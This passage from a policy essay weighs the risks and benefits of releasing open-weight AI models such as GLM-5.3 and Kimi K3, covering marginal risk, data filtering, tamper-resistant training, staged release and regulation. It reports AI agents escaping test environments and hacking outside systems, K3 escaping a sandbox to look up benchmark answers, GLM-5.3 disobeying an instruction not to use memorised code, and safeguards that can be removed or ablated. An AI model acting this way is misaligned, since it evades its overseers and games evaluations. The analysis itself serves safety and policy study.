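The last gap, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, covers only building exploits, at which GLM-5.3 is unusually good. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat leading American models on one test of finding flaws but did worse on other security and coding tests. An index that averages several skills will therefore show a longer gap than a test of the model's best skill.

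AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its own results suggest the gap has narrowed. Barry's later figure does not show that it has widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests. AISI also warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since come close on at least one important skill.

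### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues give the main reply to such findings in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that a dangerous capability is not enough to justify restricting a release. Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and other AI models, so the important quantity is the marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds:

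$$\Delta H = E[H \mid \text{release}] - E[H \mid \text{no release}]$$

Here *H* is the amount of harm and *E* its expected value. To estimate the difference, Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to identify a specific threat and find out how common it already is and how well existing defences work. Evaluators should then look for evidence that the open model makes the threat worse, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. For example, if scammers can already write or buy convincing emails cheaply, a test showing that a model can write one is weak evidence of marginal risk.

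For gpt-oss, the comparison with other open models is roughly what this argument requires. How much GLM-5.3 added to the danger depends on what it is compared with. It added little to Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, but most criminals could not use Mythos Preview. They could pay for other strong closed models, whose developers try to block attacks and close accounts. GLM-5.3 was clearly better at some of the hardest tasks than GLM-5.2, the best open alternative in AISI's tests. It probably did add to the danger, because it combined a rare skill with weak safeguards and unrestricted access.

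A series of releases creates a further problem for the argument. If each new open model makes attackers 10 per cent more effective than the last, its developer can fairly describe the added risk as small, but after seven such releases attackers are almost twice as effective as at the start. Tse and colleagues accept marginal risk as a useful measure but, for this reason, recommend periodic reviews of the total risk. Zhang adds that evaluators often struggle to agree on what would have happened without a release.

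### Whether the cost of running a model protects anyone

Another reply is that few attackers can run the largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that these models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mainly from groups with plenty of both.

Hardware is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Saxe says in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that eight Nvidia H200 chips are enough to run GLM-5.2 privately, and that compressed versions will need less. This is plausible, since eight of these chips hold about 1,130 gigabytes and the 744 billion parameters of the earlier GLM-5 take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, eight chips would cost $576 a day. For a smaller "flash" model in the GLM series, jyn guesses in *a year to fix security* that the necessary hardware would cost $5,000 to $15,000. However, the tests of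 GLM-5.3 do not show how much of its hacking ability a smaller or heavily compressed model would keep.

Attacks can also be cheap. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. In AISI's tests, a full attempt on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At their developers' list prices, the same number of tokens would have cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. These are prices for a hosted service, where the host could notice an attack. An attacker who wants to avoid being noticed by a host must pay for chips, including their idle time.

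Public serving code weakens the argument from cost, mainly by reducing the expertise needed to run a model. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's compressed and sparse attention, and a group with only the weights would have to write fast kernels for both. With vLLM or SGLang, the group can install the same tested software that a hospital or university uses.

The code also cuts the cost per token. Better software alone reduced the cost of running DeepSeek V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200 by about 40 per cent in its first six weeks. If computing were the entire cost, a similar gain would lower the price of a $1,000 exploit to $600. That saving would hardly affect a criminal who expects to earn far more from a single attack, but it would matter to someone planning thousands of attempts.

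Small groups get only part of these savings. They still have to store the weights, and many of the largest gains come from spreading experts across dozens of chips and answering many users at once. Nobody seems to have measured what an attack costs with and without the public code. The danger comes from the weights, because the code has no hacking ability of its own. The code makes the weights easier and cheaper to use, which saves money for defenders as well as attackers.

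### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Supporters of open release argue that it makes AI safer by letting more people examine the models. A researcher with the weights can record the vectors that pass between a model's layers, change parts of the network and observe the effect. Others can repeat the experiment later on the same model, whereas a closed service may have replaced its model by then. AISI, which warns about the dangers of open weights, says that some of its safety research depends on them.

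One finding that required such access concerns the "safety gap", the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards in place and what it can do without them:

$$G = s_{\text{removed}} - s_{\text{intact}}$$

In 2025, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues measured how open-weight models of different sizes scored on dangerous tasks with and without their safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite their main result, that the gap between the two scores grows with the size of the model. A likely reason is that a small model has little dangerous knowledge for its refusals to hide, while a large one has more. The researchers had to remove the safeguards themselves, which they could not have done through an ordinary paid interface. The result also matters for closed models, because a large model that refuses every dangerous request in a test could become very dangerous if somebody stole its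 weights.

Findings from open models may not always carry over to closed ones, since developers of closed models use different data and training methods. A lot of useful scrutiny also does not need the weights. Researchers at Irregular added flaws to open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. Comparing the altered program with the memorised original can reveal the added flaw, so a high score may partly measure memory. Irregular had already seen the same behaviour in closed models.

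The scores that make GLM-5.3 look dangerous may partly reflect memory. V8 and the programs in Anthropic's second test are open source, so the model may have seen some of the relevant code, including later fixes, during training. But memory cannot easily explain the previously unknown flaws it found in a browser.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use open models on code they don't want to send to another company. A bank, for example, can scan its private software on its own servers, and nobody can raise the price or withdraw the model halfway through. Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media. It rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. This is the company's own count, and the number of flaws that maintainers confirmed and fixed would better measure the benefit.

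Closed models can also help defenders. The organisations that Anthropic selected to use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Open release mainly helps defenders that no laboratory would select, such as small companies and volunteer projects.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and Lee's study of Firefox shows how attackers can exploit the delay. Firefox's developers publish their source code, so a security fix can show attackers where a flaw is before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build its exploits, which needed only one click from the victim. Here, faster updates would help more than a better tool for finding flaws. jyn thinks AI can find and repair flaws quickly enough, and also considers getting the repairs to users the hard part.

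Attackers also have the advantage of needing only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term, but this is opinion rather than measurement. Which side benefits more probably differs between organisations. A browser maker that updates its users' software automatically can benefit from an open model much sooner than a factory whose machines have gone years without software updates.

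### The pace of development

The arguments about misuse and scrutiny are about what released models can do. Another concern is that published techniques speed up AI development, leaving less time for safety work. Everyone might reach each level of capability sooner, or rivals might get closer to the leaders, who would then feel less able to delay a release for more testing.

The simple model of progress used earlier for the gap between laboratories gives a sense of the size of both effects. Suppose a laboratory's effective compute grows tenfold each year. A method that makes training *m* times as efficient then brings its later models forward by this many years:

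$$t = \frac{\log m}{\log 10}$$

A method that saves 20 per cent of the compute makes a lab 1.25 times as efficient, which moves its progress forward by about five weeks. Five such methods together move it forward by just under six months. If everybody adopts them, the leaders keep their lead, but governments and safety researchers have that much less time to prepare for each new level of capability. If only the followers gain, a rival that was a year behind will be about six months behind, and the leader could not pause for longer than that without losing its lead.

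Those who are less worried reply that compute determines how fast AI develops. Laboratories need chips to use any method, and Epoch AI attributes the steady gap between large and small laboratories mainly to compute. In the model above, a single method also gives a one-time gain, while compute grows every year. But laboratories publish new methods every year, so the gains can accumulate. The effects of efficiency and compute multiply, so it is misleading to treat either one alone as the cause of progress.

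How much published methods sped up the leading laboratories, and how wide the gap between laboratories is, both depend on whether the leaders had already invented those methods in secret. Outsiders would need to know when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first used each method.

There is even less evidence about how open releases affect safety work, such as whether a particular release has ever led a laboratory to shorten its tests or launch a model early. Release dates don't show this, because a laboratory can also launch early when its model is ready early. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public even though competitors were close behind, so competition does not always force an immediate release. Its decision gave defenders only four to five months before GLM-5.3 became available. DeepSeek's sparse attention may have shortened this period, since hacking agents work through very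 long texts and the method processes these with less computation. But nobody has shown how much later Z.ai would have produced a similar model without it.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework for open models because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Their companion framework for AI models in general covers the risk, so they are not dismissing it altogether. Z.ai, which co-wrote the open-model framework, has a commercial interest in open release, but its position still deserves an answer on the merits.

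Publishing a model's weights does not make the model more inclined to disobey, and closed models have also caused problems of this kind. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes cases in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic reported some of them, and independent researchers reported others. The most capable models, which would probably be the hardest to control, are still closed.

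The strongest objection to open release is that it makes it harder to respond when something goes wrong. The developer of a closed model can look for the problem across its whole service, correct the model for every customer or switch it off. With an open model, nobody knows where all the copies are, and each operator decides whether to install a correction. An agent that tried to keep running against its operator's wishes could also download its own weights instead of stealing them, and would then need only access to enough chips.

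Tse and colleagues accept several premises of this objection. They write that flaws in a popular open model, including an ability to deceive the systems that monitor it, can spread to many products, and that fixes reach only those who choose to install them. They also list a model's own misalignment among the sources of danger, and say that open release widens every category on that list. If these points count towards accidents and misuse, they seem to count towards loss of control too.

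Irregular's experiments with GLM-5.3 include a mild example of behaviour that a developer would want to correct in every copy of a model. The researchers explicitly told the model not to write out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answers. If Z.ai trained a more obedient version, the copies that people had already downloaded would still behave as before.

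The lack of evidence is also weak reassurance, because developers cannot observe what happens to an open model after release, and an incident on a private server might never become public. A fair comparison would need reports of similar incidents with open and closed models, and a record of how long it took to correct or switch off every running copy after each incident. For an open model, nobody could be sure that every copy had been found.

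## Ways to share techniques while limiting danger

Nobody can recall the weights of an open model, so a developer that worries about misuse has to act before it publishes them. But it doesn't have to keep everything secret, because it can publish methods, kernels and weights separately.

### What each kind of release passes on

| Release | Techniques that spread | Capabilities that spread | What outside researchers lose | Example |
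|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | The method, as far as the paper explains it | None directly | Tested code and a model to examine | ByteDance's hyper-connections |
| Paper and kernels | The method and a fast implementation | None directly | A model to examine | Gated DeltaNet |
| Weights with hazardous material removed | The architecture, model code and serving code | Most general abilities, and some dangerous ones | The chance to study what the developer removed | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
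| Full weights and serving code | The same | Everything the model can do | Usually the training data and training code | Kimi K3 |

Publishing a paper doesn't give anyone a working model, and readers may have to discover the method's weaknesses themselves. For example, DeepSeek's engineers had to work out why hyper-connections made training unstable before they could use them in a large model. Sharing kernels saves rivals more work than a paper does, but kernels are useless to attackers who don't have capable weights to run.

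If Moonshot had published K3's technical report and kernels but kept the weights private, other laboratories could still have copied most of the design, but outsiders could not have independently tested the full model or examined its internal workings. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives examples of what researchers have learned from such access, including that a model stops refusing harmful requests when a single direction is removed from its internal vectors. Researchers can make such discoveries on weaker open models, but they then have to guess whether they hold for the strongest ones.

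A lab can reduce this loss by publishing a method along with a small model that uses it, as Moonshot did with Kimi Linear. Others can then test the method without getting a model close to the frontier. This seems a better compromise than publishing only a paper, although some problems appear only in larger models. It doesn't address concerns about the pace of AI development, since the method still spreads.

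### Removing dangerous material from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is safer if it never reads dangerous material. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with unfiltered data and others with filtered data. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, and fewer than 10 per cent of documents were flagged. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, while another used a small AI classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. The classifier needed less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

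The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Some were too easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

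The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, whereas people can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred. This is a big improvement, but the attack took two Nvidia H200 chips only about 17 hours, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. It also used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. A well-funded group could spend a thousand times as much, and the experiment doesn't show how well the models would withstand that.

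A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. They point out that a person who can find such documents with a search tool could read them directly, so the model may not add much. That is a fair reply for a single abstract, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can read and combine hundreds of papers.

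How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but is much less effective against general tendencies, such as toxicity, or knowledge of very narrow topics. OpenAI's researchers found that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another fails. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

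### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score

Moonshot tried something similar to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit flaws grew steadily during later training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

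Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
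| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot did not release the version that scored 90.5 per cent. The model it did release, K3.1 Pro, scored 47.7 points higher on hacking than K3. Without the cuts to security material, the gain would have been 57.2 points, so the cuts prevented only a sixth of the increase.

Even that difference may not matter much to an attacker, who can make more than the three attempts each model had at a task. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model would succeed about 43 per cent of the time on a single attempt. With five attempts, it would then solve more tasks than the unreleased version solved in three. But because of the missing training, the released model may be unable to solve some tasks however often an attacker tries.

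Moonshot's result is much weaker than the one for biology, probably for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 already knew about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. Second, the two subjects involve different kinds of knowledge. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of particular experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents. Hacking depends more on understanding how programs work, and a developer can't remove that understanding without making the model worse at programming.

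Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep open weights from pushing the limits of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts also kept the model from passing V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download. This makes the release easier to defend by the standard of marginal risk. But if every developer only has to stay behind the leading closed models, open models will keep getting better at hacking as the closed ones do.

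### Training that resists tampering

A developer can try to make dangerous knowledge hard to use after the model has learned it, instead of filtering it out of the training data. Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal vectors while ordinary text does not. O'Brien and colleagues found that this worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody changed the weights, but quickly stopped working when they trained the model further, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could accidentally disable the safeguard.

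Extra training with circuit breaking helped where filtering failed, making filtered models much worse at using dangerous information in a prompt. But no combination of defenses held up against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The team also tried teaching models false facts about biological threats, which didn't help and often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

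"Unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, have a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, and that researchers have broken leading methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough training can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the attack too expensive. That could still be worth doing, because a safeguard that costs $100,000 to break would stop most amateurs, at least until somebody who had broken it shared the result.

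Some researchers are trying to put dangerous abilities into a separate part of the network during training, which the developer can then leave out of the public release. This would suit open models well, because the published files would never contain those abilities. So far it has worked only in small models. Others propose encrypting the weights so that they run only with an authorised key. This would protect them better but remove much of what makes open weights useful, and nobody has shown it working on a leading model.

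### Holding weights back for review

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners some time to look for flaws before attackers could run the model privately. But two weeks is very little time for maintainers to write fixes and for millions of users to install them. Anthropic gave its partners months with Mythos Preview before an open model came close to matching it.

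A delay can also let governments test a model before its weights are public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service eleven days before it published the weights. In between, UK AISI and CAISI examined the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that the model was far behind the leading closed models. AISI still planned to run its standard tests once the weights were public, according to Import AI (2026).

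Eleven days were not enough to find every problem. Constantin reports that in August, when the weights were already public, K3 drew attention for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By contrast, Casper and colleagues note that when an update in April 2025 made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone.

Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, did most of its testing before releasing its Inkling models in July 2026. It tested them itself and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, since anyone with the weights could do the same. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company released the larger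 model's weights at launch but held back those of Inkling-Small until it finished testing.

Thinking Machines also proposes letting customers train a model on the company's servers before it publishes the weights. Researchers could use their own data and training methods, while the company watched for abuse and closed abusers' accounts. This preserves many of the benefits of open weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Tse and colleagues note that customers of such services have also overridden safeguards. The company can at least stop serving an altered model once it discovers the problem.

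Delaying a model's release protects people only if they use the time to prepare and no rival publishes a similar model in the meantime. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The cautious developer then loses users and publicity without preventing anyone from getting the capability.

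### Whether a developer could apply the proposed thresholds

In a July 2025 proposal that appeared online in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues argue that how openly a model is shared should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, researchers would need approval to download it, as they now do for medical data in the UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

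Approved downloads depend on every recipient keeping the files secret. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. The closed environment is therefore safer, but it is expensive to run, and researchers have to trust the developer to let them do inconvenient work. The larger gap in the proposal is that Özcan and colleagues set no thresholds, leaving these to government safety institutes and subject experts. A developer that copied the tiers today would have to decide for itself which model belongs in which.

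The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai developed together, is more detailed. It sorts models into zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even if somebody removes the safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages or restrict access |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspend the release |

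To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, the worst it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no separate test for each. They say an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, but they do not say how much lower.

GLM-5.3 is a good test of the framework because Z.ai helped to write it. The model was almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, and simple techniques got past its safeguards. It was very unlikely to qualify as green, and Z.ai's staged release resembles what the framework prescribes for yellow models. But the framework does not specify what evidence allows a developer to move from one stage to the next. Safety training during the delay could not reliably change how the model would behave after somebody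 removed that training. Full publication therefore made sense only if Z.ai thought that risk was acceptable or that defenders had become much better prepared within two weeks.

The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. If a model exceeds them, the developer should arrange an outside audit and monitor the model continuously after release, although Tse and colleagues explain elsewhere that developers can't monitor downloaded copies. A model at "parity" needs standard evaluations, and one "well below" needs less testing. The framework gives no figure to separate the two, so two honest developers could easily put K3.1 Pro in different groups.

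A developer can therefore use the framework as a checklist, but not to calculate an answer. To turn it into a rule, the developer would have to choose the test, the attacker's budget and the highest acceptable score before seeing any results. For example, it might hold back the weights if $10,000 of additional training raised the model's exploit score more than five points above that of the best open model. These numbers are arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the developer had kept to them. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its plan has the same gap, and promises to publish access criteria and conditions for stopping a release.

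### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

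To qualify, a developer must publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use, set limits based on the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences qualify. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because large hosts need a separate agreement, and GLM-5.3's security review for the largest hosts creates a similar problem.

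The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whatever their licence. Their developers must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For open models, the law has most of its effect before release, because protection against theft does little once the weights are public and a developer may never hear of an incident on somebody else's server.

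The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of active parameters *N* by the number of training tokens *D*:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Methods that save computation can keep a capable model below the threshold, but the Commission can still designate such a model itself, taking other evidence into account.

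Somebody who modifies a model can also become legally responsible for it as its provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about a 600th of that amount. People who strip the safeguards from a model will therefore rarely reach this threshold, even if they make the model far more dangerous. They may still face punishment under other laws for what they do with it.

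### American rules and Chinese models

Members of the US Congress have proposed bills on frontier AI, but none has become law. For downloadable weights, the most important part of any such bill is when its duties apply. A regulator that must approve a model before release can stop the developer from publishing the weights, while one that can act only after release can make American hosts stop offering the model but can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

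California's AI law, SB 53, has no general exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it, which covers publishing the weights. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 30 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3's training. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June 2026. A small company can therefore publish a powerful model without the duties a larger one would have.

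Opponents of restrictions on open weights stress that open models are valuable to defenders. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Nvidia announced an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Tse and colleagues cite the announcement for the argument that defenders can adapt open models to their own systems and depend less on a few closed companies. The argument is strongest for models whose abilities attackers already have, and weaker for a model that would give both attackers and defenders new abilities.

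American officials have also considered restricting Chinese models. In July, according to Constantin, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The government could also block the agreements that K3's licence requires from large hosts, which Interconnected identified as a weak point. Blocking them could reduce Moonshot's income and make American companies less dependent on its models. It would do little to stop criminals, who can download the weights elsewhere and run them privately.

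A ban on Chinese weights also wouldn't remove Chinese techniques from American AI. Nvidia's engineers could still read DeepSeek's papers, and vLLM would still contain code that DeepSeek and Moonshot contributed. A broader ban on code from Chinese companies would hurt American users, who would have to replace kernels they rely on while laboratories elsewhere kept using them.
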